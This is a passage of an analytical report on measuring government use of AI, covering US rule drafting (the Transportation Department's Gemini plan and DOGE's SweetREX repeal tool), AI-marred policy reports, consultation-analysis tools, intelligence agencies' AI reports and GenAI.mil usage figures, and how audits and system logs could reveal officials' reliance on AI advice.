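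Estimating total use from exposed cases is even less reliable. At the first year's rates, one in 500 rulings prepared with AI is exposed, so Neals's and Wingate's two orders would imply about 1,000 such rulings. At the second year's rates, they would imply 4,000. Even if the rates were known exactly, two cases are so few that chance alone would widen the first estimate to a range of about 120 to 3,600.

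Courts could remove much of this uncertainty by auditing a random sample of their own rulings. Staff could check every citation and quotation in 1,000 recent orders against the original sources and publish the share of orders with mistakes. This would measure errors without relying on opposing parties or senators to notice them, although someone would still have to establish which errors came from AI. The audit would not detect that a model had left a real precedent out of a memo, or that a judge had adopted a plausible recommendation without reading the briefs.

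## What leaks and public records show about rule drafting and policy analysis

Most of what is known about AI in US rule drafting comes from employees who talked to reporters and from documents that campaign groups obtained under freedom of information law. These sources show what officials wanted AI to do, which published rules do not, but they provide much weaker evidence of whether officials went on to use it that way.

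### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use its own version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 staff had attended a demonstration in December 2025, and one of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, entered some keywords and got back a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the legally binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

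At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, which can otherwise take months or years. According to the meeting notes, he also said the department wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

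These figures do not show who would make the decisions. Staff could make the important decisions about what a rule should require and still have Gemini write 90% of the words. A 20-minute draft also leaves people nearly all of the 30 days to work on it. The keywords are more worrying because someone who types in only a topic leaves the model to propose whom the rule covers, what it requires and why. One employee came away thinking the job would be to "proofread this machine product".

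Some of this was probably salesmanship. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that, and one called it "a marketing thing". The best evidence that the department has used AI to write rules is one second-hand account. An employee briefed on the matter said it had already drafted an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule with AI.

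ProPublica did not name that rule, and no one appears to have publicly matched it to a published rule. Without a title or a number for its docket (the rule's public file), outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has been published or whether the docket mentions AI. A docket that didn't mention AI would prove little, because agencies have no general duty to disclose their use of it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued an order on AI, dated 26 August, that requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The order does not define a final action document, so it is unclear whether proposed rules count, and it sets no minimum for the review. It also requires the department to destroy AI prompts and outputs after seven days, unless staff have moved them into an official filing system as records. The usual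 public comment period is much longer than that, so the prompts may be gone by the time anyone asks how the department used Gemini.

### A tool for choosing which rules to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had gone further in 2025 with a tool that recommended which regulations to repeal. The Washington Post obtained a 1 July 2025 slide deck about the tool, which Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* excerpts at length. The plan was to run about 200,000 federal regulations through the tool and eliminate about half. According to the slides, the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

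Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed at least hundreds of lines of the department's regulations. The excerpts contain no such confirmation for the consumer bureau, and the 100% figure could represent very few items because the total is not given.

The tool became known as SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, was a third-year economics undergraduate. It runs mainly on Gemini. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes HUD documents about the tool that the advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained. For each regulation, the tool would recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete". Lawyers would review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions told staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the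 default case", and the quoted parts asked for a rationale, entered in a spreadsheet, only from staff who disagreed.

This is the clearest known example of an agency making it harder to depart from AI advice than to follow it. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE's plans also allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated repeal proposal. A person could read about 2,900 words in that time, but could hardly look up the statute and check the tool's reading of it. Reviewing all 1,083 sections at that rate would have taken 217 hours, or about nine working days for three people, so the reported pace is compatible with somebody having looked at every section.

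Some staff did check the AI's work properly. One HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places it had wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond its statute. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reports that HUD said the tool was not meant to replace staff judgment. The completed spreadsheets and the final decisions would show how often staff disagreed with the AI and how often their objections prevailed, but nobody appears to have published either figure.

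The software accounts for only part of this influence. People at DOGE chose the default, and Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the tool targeted rules that imposed costs on private enterprise, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications. HUD's staff would have lost just as much control if a team of interns had filled in the same spreadsheet under the same instructions. But AI made it easy to do this work for a thousand sections at once, and within DOGE's criteria the model's reading of each statute determined what went on the list.

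It is unknown how many rules changed as a result. FedScoop's source, who knew the released documents, could not tell whether HUD had rescinded or written any rule on SweetREX's advice, and said the Federal Register would not show it. HUD's AI inventory does not list the tool. DOGE had aimed to finish by 20 January 2026, but Ascher and Lewis noted early that year that the large number of repeals expected had yet to reach the White House for review. Democracy Forward has sued HUD and three other agencies for more records.

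The Treasury's inventory, published in January 2026, lists the similar tool for finding and redrafting rules that *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* mentions. The entry shows that a second department was at least developing such a tool, but not whether staff have used it to repeal any rules. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* notes that the inventory has no public edit history, so readers can't easily see whether an entry has changed.

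### Choosing, drafting and answering comments

Skerry points out in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that SweetREX could do all three main jobs in rulemaking: choosing which rules to change, drafting the text, and analysing public comments. Choosing the rules probably influences outcomes the most. Lawyers, commenters and courts can object to a bad repeal once an agency proposes it, but by then the tool has already picked the rule, and hardly anyone reviews the rules it passed over.

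The choice matters even more when no comment period follows. Government Executive (2026) reports that in 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, with each answer limited to fewer than 120 characters. The public learned of this only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

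A model that drafts a rule has less influence over the policy if an official has given it detailed instructions. If the official has supplied only a topic, the model has nearly as much influence as if it had chosen the policy. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, gave a model more freedom to draft a final rule and compared the result with the Transportation Department's real one. The model's policy recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on their evidence. Its explanations were cursory, though it did better at summarising comments. The model is now about two years old, and one rule is a small sample, so this is poor evidence about the quality of drafts today. It is still worth testing whether newer models give too much weight to the number of comments, because commenters can use AI too. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the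 Hype*, recounts that an air quality board in Southern California rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

Sorting comments usually has the least influence, because the agency has already settled on a proposal by then. It can still change an outcome if the summary omits a serious objection. DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the review of 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4, according to FedScoop. That is a cut from about 1.3 seconds per comment to less than a tenth of a second. Even 1.3 seconds is too short for people to read every comment, though mass campaigns do produce many identical ones. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks.

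Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in Government Executive's report that officials who use AI to sort public comments could just as easily tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. The report cites no evidence that an agency has done so. Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, sued the Education Department in October 2025 to find out how extensively it had used AI on public comments, after responses that appeared to involve AI.

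### Invented sources and analysed consultations

Policy reports reach officials before any rule exists, and errors in some of them have revealed AI use, as errors in court rulings have. In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some links in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's software, good evidence that somebody had used ChatGPT or a related tool to find sources. The health department corrected the references and said the substance had not changed.

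That is quite likely true, but not very reassuring. Kennedy had held many of the report's views for years, so AI probably didn't supply its conclusions. But if the conclusions didn't depend on the studies, the references only gave the appearance of support, and an official who trusted them would have overestimated the evidence.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version, released in October 2025, had 127 references, down from 141, and disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, while the department maintained that the recommendations stood. Deloitte had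 used the model to help assess whether the system's computer code matched its requirements, which is part of the analysis itself. Checking the references would not show whether that assessment was correct, and an inventory of the department's own AI tools could easily miss one used by a consultant.

The UK government has tested one of its tools more openly. Consult, built by its Incubator for AI, finds the themes in responses to a public consultation and then assigns each response to them. Its first live trial was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures with more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked and refined the themes, and reviewers checked the assignments. The agreement between Consult and the reviewers gave an F1 score of 0.76, where:

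F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of Consult's theme labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that Consult found. If the two were equal, Consult would have missed about a quarter of the reviewers' labels, and the reviewers would have rejected about a quarter of the labels it gave. People also disagree about themes, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard.

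In a later exercise for a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking. The checking time averages about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked samples or themes rather than every answer. This is a reasonable way to learn what most people think. It is riskier for a US regulation, where the most important comment may be the only one of its kind, and a tool that scores well on themes can still miss it.

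The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan for using AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system is to link laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. He later announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. If AI proposes which laws to amend, it will have the most influential role. There is little evidence of use, because the announcements describe a system and a target but do not identify any laws that AI helped to write.

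A much smaller case is better documented. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, which his colleagues had not known when they voted for it.

### Whether an AI-drafted rule can be lawful

The Administrative Procedure Act bans arbitrary rules, which in effect requires agencies to make reasoned decisions. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, an agency violates this requirement if it ignores an important aspect of a problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency can meet the requirement with reasons that an AI model wrote.

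Bridget Dooling argues that it can't. In Ascher, in *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, which Dooling co-wrote, her position is that AI-drafted justifications are unlawful because decision makers have to do the reasoning themselves. Ascher and Lewis make a more limited case against rubber-stamping:

- Agencies must explain and defend the mathematical models behind a rule, so they should also have to explain how they chose, prompted and checked a language model.
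- They must consider significant comments, and a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach that duty.
- Officials may not have an "unalterably closed mind", but a prompt can make a model incapable of questioning its instructions.

The second argument seems the strongest, because courts could apply it to a machine's summary without deciding whether machines can reason. The third is the weakest. Ascher and Lewis themselves say that no challenger is known to have met its standard, and an official who reads the output of a model with a fixed prompt can still change their mind.

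Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel argue that a court will probably not ask how an agency used AI if the published rule is well reasoned. Courts have long been reluctant to examine officials' private reasoning, and they don't strike down a rule because a junior lawyer wrote the preamble. Cary Coglianese similarly expects AI to matter legally mainly where it makes an agency's work worse, although he also warns that models can produce confident "bluster" on policy questions they can't answer. Adam Crews warns that arguing for a duty to disclose AI use could backfire, because much of the case law behind it comes from judges in the 1960s and 1970s, and today's courts may ask where the statute requires disclosure and overturn those precedents instead.

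Orbea and Froude take a middle position in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*. They would have courts review a rule more closely when AI drafts its substance, or when the rule affects rights or safety. This is sensible, but a court first has to know that the agency used AI.

Even supporters of AI-assisted repeal see a risk in careless drafting. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* favours using AI to search existing regulations for duplication and departures from statute. It also warns that agencies are usually held to the reasoning they publish, so a court might strike down a final rule over a minor error.

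Jones and Ünel are probably right about what most courts will do. If so, lawsuits will catch rules with visible mistakes but miss polished rules that nobody at the agency thought through. In an essay for Notice & Comment, Tara Aida describes how this could happen. A notice could answer every comment in detail and look like perfect compliance, although no official had read even the best comments in full.

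### What outsiders can count

Someone without access to an agency's drafts can still look for changes in its published work, but each of the measures below can change for reasons other than AI use.

| Measure | Possible sign of heavy AI use | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from proposal to final rule | A sharp fall for rules of similar difficulty | Few comments, or pressure from political leaders |
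| Pages per staff member | A sudden rise | Contractors, or long passages copied from older rules |
| Unanswered comments | More serious objections without a reply | Staff judged them insignificant or answered them as a group |
| Metadata | A long document with a few minutes of editing time | Someone pasted finished text into a new file |
| Contracts | Purchases of drafting or comment-sorting software | Staff use it for other work, or not at all |
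| Staff losses | Output holds up after rule writers leave | The office dropped other work |

The first measure misses the step that the Transportation Department wants to speed up. The department's 30-day target ends when a draft goes to the White House, before the public sees a proposal. A monitor should also record when a planned rule first appears in the government's regulatory agenda and when the White House logs its arrival. Both dates are public. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking Guidance and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) restored and expanded rulemaking procedures in April, so a later change in timing may have nothing to do with Gemini.

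Staff cuts distort the number of pages published per employee. ProPublica reported that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, or about 7%, including more than 100 lawyers. If the remaining staff published as many pages as before, pages per employee would rise by about 7.5% without any AI. Counting only the people who write rules would be better, but outsiders rarely know how many there are.

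Contract values are even less informative, since in 2025 the federal government negotiated a price of 47 cents per agency for Google's government version of Gemini. A contract's description of the work is more useful, especially if an agency pays a company to sort comments on a named rule.

Unanswered comments are the most useful of these measures because they bear on what the agency considered, but AI use could raise or lower their number. A careless summary would leave more objections without a reply, while a model that drafts the responses could answer all of them, as in Aida's example. A monitor could have lawyers pick out the serious objections to a proposal before the final rule appears, then check whether the agency's replies address their substance. Doing the same for rules from before 2022 would show how often people missed or dismissed such objections without AI.

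In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) suggests using comments on proposed rules to press the Transportation Department to disclose whether it used AI.

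## What can be learned about intelligence and security agencies

An intelligence assessment has no public docket or comment period, and the public AI inventory leaves out the CIA and the Defense Department. Outsiders have to piece together how these agencies use AI from speeches, staff journals, budgets, audits, committee reports and leaks. The agencies write or approve much of this material.

### Who controls the evidence

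The table ranks the sources from the most to the least independent of the agency.

| Source | The agency's control | What it can show about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks | None over publication | Real instructions, errors and review times |
| Judicial commissioners | Little, since judges can inspect its files | Whether intrusive uses are lawful and proportionate |
| Legislative committees and their auditors | It supplies most of the information | Spending, staffing and compliance |
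| Inspectors general | They work within it, but also report to Congress | Whether staff follow policy |
| Budgets and contracts | It writes them, under legal duties | What it buys |
| Agency journals | It reviews articles before publication | What worries its staff |
| Officials' speeches | Complete | Plans and chosen successes |

An independent source can still mislead. The main evidence that Israeli officers reviewed some AI-suggested targets only briefly comes from soldiers who talked to journalists, and outsiders can't tell how typical those cases were. A journal article can also be franker than its place in the table suggests. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) thanks the CIA's prepublication review board, but such reviewers look mainly for secrets and do let critical articles through. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence*, in the same journal, warns that the intelligence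 agencies could become obsolete.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, but leaves most of the detail to a classified annex that legislators can see but not share. The total doesn't show how much would go to AI. CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) has been only slightly more specific about purchases. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, he reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months but didn't say how many involved AI.

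Committees also rely on reports that the agencies write for them, and AI now drafts some of these. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describes loading the source papers into a model and getting a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The time saved is attractive because Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these are probably routine, but Congress asks for reports partly to make officials look into a subject, and a committee could now receive a good summary of papers that no official has read.

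Auditors have mostly examined how agencies oversee AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by GAO, Congress's auditor, that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In an earlier review, GAO recommended improvements to the department's AI strategy, and it accepted that a new annual review process met one of those recommendations. The DOD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance (2024) set out to assess how well that office had developed AI strategy and policy. Such audits can establish that a policy exists and that too few people enforce it, but they do not show how often an officer follows a model's advice. Inspectors general are also less secure in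 their posts than their legal position suggests. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general, along with many others, in January 2025.

Britain gives judges a larger role. A judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who examine the agencies' records. The commissioner's technical advisers have published guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. The guidance gives inspectors good questions to ask, but it does not measure how much the agencies use AI. Since warrants govern the collection and examination of data, the commissioners are better placed to notice AI that searches people's messages than AI that drafts an assessment. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a wider remit and can see secret material,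 though the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports.

### The CIA's "autonomous" report

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave an unusually specific account of his agency's AI use at a Washington summit run by the policy institute SCSP. Defense One reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis predicted that AI "coworkers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within about two years, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

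The figure of 300 projects is hard to interpret because sources describe the projects' status differently. Defense One reports that the agency "had" them, while Simple News Channel (2026), which reposted Politico's story on the speech, says the agency was testing them. Legal Tech Monitor (2026), an account by someone who listened to the speech, calls them active initiatives. The figure would also count a translation system used by thousands of officers the same as a trial that three people abandoned after a month.

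Accounts differ even more about the report. SCSP described it in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary of its own event. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* summarised Politico's story. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) appeared eight days after the speech.

| Account | How it describes the report |
| --- | --- |
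| SCSP | "AI-assisted" |
| Defense One | AI generated it |
| Simple News Channel, reposting Politico | "autonomous" |
| The Decoder, citing Politico | "fully autonomous" |
| Semafor | "without human involvement" |

None of these accounts quotes Ellis calling the report autonomous. They quote him using the word only to describe the "autonomous mission partner" he expects AI to be within a decade. He may well have used it about the report too. But The Decoder relied on Politico, and Semafor uses the same quotation about coworkers that Politico did, so the three strongest versions could all come from one reporter's choice of word.

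Even if Ellis did say "autonomous", the word could describe several different processes. An analyst might have chosen the question and the sources, had a model write the text, and approved it unchanged. A model might have chosen the sources as well. Or the report might have gone straight from the software to its readers. The accounts do not establish whether anybody reviewed the report, what it was about or who used it. Ellis's assurance that "human beings are the ones making key decisions" was about the CIA's plans in general. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, told the same summit that analysts should be free to experiment without exposing unrefined output to policymakers. If the CIA works that way, the report may have been a trial that no policymaker saw.

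Legal Tech Monitor calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. Reports from that directorate typically pass on what a source said, and analysts elsewhere then interpret it. Using a model to write up a source's information would be a much smaller step than using one to assess whether a foreign government is about to start a war. The link to the Directorate of Operations comes from a single listener, though, and Politico's story presented the report as part of the agency's analytic work.

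The speech is decent evidence that AI wrote most or all of at least one CIA report, but it provides no evidence that AI determined the agency's view on any question.

### Geospatial products

The CIA's report is probably not the first that an agency has written with no human involvement, although Semafor suggests it may be. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said that his agency had begun to issue some products from a template with no human hands involved in producing or disseminating them. His statement was more informative than Ellis's because it covered delivery to readers.

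A template also limits what the software can decide. If the software records which ships were in a harbour on a given day, people have already chosen the harbour, the question and the format, and the software only fills in the answer. It would gain more effective authority if it also chose which harbours to report, because readers would never learn about the ones it left out. To judge how important these products are, outsiders would need to know what share of NGA's output they make up, how often they are wrong and who picks their subjects.

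*AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is building AI and data management into its core expectations for jobs across its workforce. Counting AI users at NGA will therefore soon reveal very little, because once nearly every analyst uses AI, the count can't show which of them still reach their own conclusions.

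### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Defense Department publishes more numbers, but mostly about office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users. The blurb for Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a later download sponsored by Google, puts the number of daily users at 1.7 million. Eleven days after Michael spoke, the department's own AI office worded its announcement more carefully, saying that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform (CDAO, 2026). That is a cumulative total, so it includes anyone who tried the platform once in December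 and never used it again.

The number of prompts sent on GenAI.mil is almost certainly too low for the platform to have 1.5 million daily users. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by late May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week, though people who joined late had less time. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would send 57 million prompts in 38 days.

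James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a better estimate in September. He said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel (about 57%) had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million (perhaps 17%) seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). As in the survey of federal judges, far more people had used AI at least once than used it often.

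Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, then attributed the 2 million figure to a senior official. It conflicts with Mazol's total, because a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, had already given 1.7 million three weeks earlier. The weekly figure may also count something other than individual people. The April figure in DefenseScoop (2026), 1.2 million "discrete users", clearly counts each person once.

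Whichever figure is right, it covers very little intelligence work. Michael said in June that he was talking about "the average employee", not military staff running operations. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that when the department added ChatGPT in August, it approved the tool for unclassified work. Mazol said the department also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks. Usage figures from those networks would be much more relevant to intelligence, but the department may be less willing to publish them.

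### An argument about how analysts think

A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal examines how generative AI may change analysts' reasoning, which user counts don't measure. It argues that earlier technology mostly changed the material analysts received, while generative AI takes part in the reasoning. A model can suggest how to frame a problem and which explanations to consider before the analyst has formed a view. A colleague can do that too, but the model is also available at every later stage and to every other analyst.

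The article predicts several harms. Analysts may give too much weight to a confident, well-organised draft, and busy ones may accept it without much thought. Junior analysts may learn less if they ask a model instead of a mentor. Analysts may also converge on the most conventional explanation, although the official standards require them to consider alternatives. As remedies, the article proposes labelling what AI contributed and which prompts produced it, using several models, protecting formal dissent and keeping audit logs that reviewers can consult after a mistaken assessment.

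The article cites research on automation bias and human cognition but contains no data of its own, whether from an experiment, a survey of analysts or a comparison of assessments written with and without AI. Part of its reasoning is also weak. It supports the claim that models cannot think by noting that a chatbot will deny it can reason, but a chatbot's answer about its own abilities is poor evidence either way. The argument about framing doesn't depend on that claim, because a list of three explanations can steer an analyst away from a fourth regardless of how the software produced the list.

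The prediction about convergence is the easiest to check. An agency could compare how many assessments contained a dissent or a serious alternative explanation before its analysts had AI with how many do now. A fall would not prove that AI was responsible, since a new director can also discourage dissent. But if dissent fell mainly in the offices that use AI most, that would be the first real support for the article.

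### The national security framework of October 2024

The US government has had rules for AI in secret systems. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and the White House issued a governance framework alongside it. Under the framework, agencies may not remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who exercise human judgment.

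The framework prohibits agencies from disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless a warning lets readers recognise it as such. It therefore permits a report with no human author if the report is labelled, so the CIA's report could have complied even if Semafor's version of events is correct. A label offers some protection by alerting policymakers to be careful, but it does not require anyone to check the report.

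Other uses count as high-impact, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or their right to enter the country. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including human oversight, much like those OMB sets for the rest of the government. They must also list their high-impact uses every year and report them to the president's national security adviser. These lists would be the secret counterpart of the public inventory and would probably have some of the same faults. Each agency decides for itself whether an AI output is a principal basis for its decisions, and because the lists are secret, journalists can't compare the agencies' answers.

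It is unclear whether the framework is still in effect. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of the policies that followed from the order. The revocation did not cancel the memorandum or the framework by name, so neither lapsed automatically. But an agency can stop following a rule it applies in secret without any public act, so an overseer with a security clearance would have to ask whether agencies still compile the lists. Officials now talk mostly about speed. Ratcliffe told his audience in June that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", but added that only people can decide which path to follow.

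### Figures a cleared overseer could publish

Some secret activities already produce public statistics. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports each year how many foreigners the government targets under its main law for warrantless surveillance, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes the number of warrants and serious errors. In February 2026, the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 intelligence reports after the president's intelligence advisory board had reviewed "hundreds" from the past decade (CIA, 2026). The review was meant to root out political bias, and critics could reasonably question whether a board that answers to the president is the right judge of that. But it shows that outsiders with clearances can read a large set of finished reports and publish the number found faulty. They should also publish how many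 they reviewed, because 19 would be nearly 10% of 200 reports but only about 2% of 900.

An inspector general, a judicial commissioner or committee staff could do the same for AI. None of the figures below would need to identify a source, a target or a subject.

| Figure | What would suggest a shift of authority | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished reports with no human author, as a share of all reports | A rise outside routine formats | Templates that record simple facts |
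| Key judgments that analysts left as the AI wrote them | A very high share on disputed questions | The analyst told the model what to conclude |
| Assessments for which an analyst recorded a view before seeing the AI's | A steady fall | Staff stopped filling in the form |
| Alerts closed without human reading | A rise, with no checks on what the software closed | A crude filter used to discard the same alerts |
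| Closed alerts that a person would have pursued, from a random sample | A higher rate than for alerts that people closed | Disagreement between reviewers |
| Assessments with a dissent or serious alternative | A fall in offices that adopt AI | A change of management |

The first figure should be easy to produce if agencies attach the warnings that the framework requires, because an overseer only has to count them. Defining a human author is harder, because an analyst could change one comma in an AI report and have it counted as human. The overseer should count a report as human only if a person wrote or substantially changed at least one key judgment, and should check a sample of drafts to see whether the agency applies that test.

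Figures about alerts need to come in pairs. Suppose an agency receives a million alerts a year and its software closes 95% of them unread. That sounds alarming, but intelligence agencies have always collected more than their staff could read, and the software may choose better than the keyword filter it replaced. So the overseer has experienced analysts read 2,000 of the closed alerts, picked at random, and they find four that someone should have pursued:

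missed alerts per year = 950,000 × 4 / 2,000 = 1,900

Because the sample contained only four misses, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 500 to 4,900. The overseer could publish the 95% figure and the 0.2% miss rate while keeping the million figure secret. Analysts should also reread a sample of the alerts that people closed, without knowing who or what closed each one. If people missed 0.5%, the software has a lower miss rate than they did, although it now also decides which alerts almost no analyst will see.

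Agencies could fairly object that publishing a percentage for a single system would help an enemy. A foreign service that learned that software closes 95% of alerts might put more effort into fooling the software, or flood it with harmless activity that resembles the real thing. The objection is much weaker for a figure that combines several agencies, appears a year late and gives only a range, such as "more than 90%". Foreign services presumably already assume that American agencies use software to filter alerts.

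Whoever compiles the figures has to choose which reports to sample, because an agency that picks them itself can leave out the embarrassing ones without falsifying anything. The overseer also needs enough staff who can read drafts and logs, and the Pentagon's AI oversight office could not fill seven of its ten posts.

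## What system logs show about use and about following AI advice

Software can record its own use, so a log doesn't depend on what officials remember or choose to disclose. A complete log of one AI-assisted decision would include the prompt, the model's output, the official's edits, the time she spent before approving the result, and the final decision.

The prompt is often the most revealing part because it can show whether a judge had made up her mind before using the chatbot. If she tells it to draft an order denying a motion because the plaintiff sued too late, she has already decided, but if she asks whether to deny the motion, she probably hasn't. The edits show whether she changed the outcome or only the wording, and the times show whether she had time to read the draft. No log covers what she read on paper or discussed with a clerk. Few logs hold all five items, because an agency's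 chatbot and its case files are usually separate systems.

### Who can obtain a log

| Who | What they can get | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency | Everything its systems keep, including the final decision | Short retention periods, and chatbots on personal phones |
| The vendor | Prompts and outputs on its own servers | Contract terms, and no view of the final decision |
| An auditor | Most of what the agency has kept | Too few staff, or a remit that covers only policy |
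| A court | Records that bear on the case before it | Legal privilege for internal deliberation |
| A member of the public | Whatever freedom of information law makes the agency release | Exemptions, redactions and delay |

The simplest obstacle to studying system logs is that agencies delete them. The US Transportation Department's order to destroy most prompts and outputs after seven days would keep nearly all outsiders from studying them. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, a reply to a request for ministers' ChatGPT records, reports no logged attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT from government-managed devices. The government keeps those access logs for only six months, and they wouldn't cover a minister's own phone, so the lack of logged attempts is weak evidence that ministers don't use ChatGPT.

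### Chats released on request

Cities in Washington state have released thousands of pages of officials' ChatGPT conversations. The reporter who requested them told the Online Journalism Awards that staff had used ChatGPT for policy documents, updates to long-term city plans, responses to auditors and replies to residents' emails. Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?* reports that Bellingham used ChatGPT to help write its draft AI policy.

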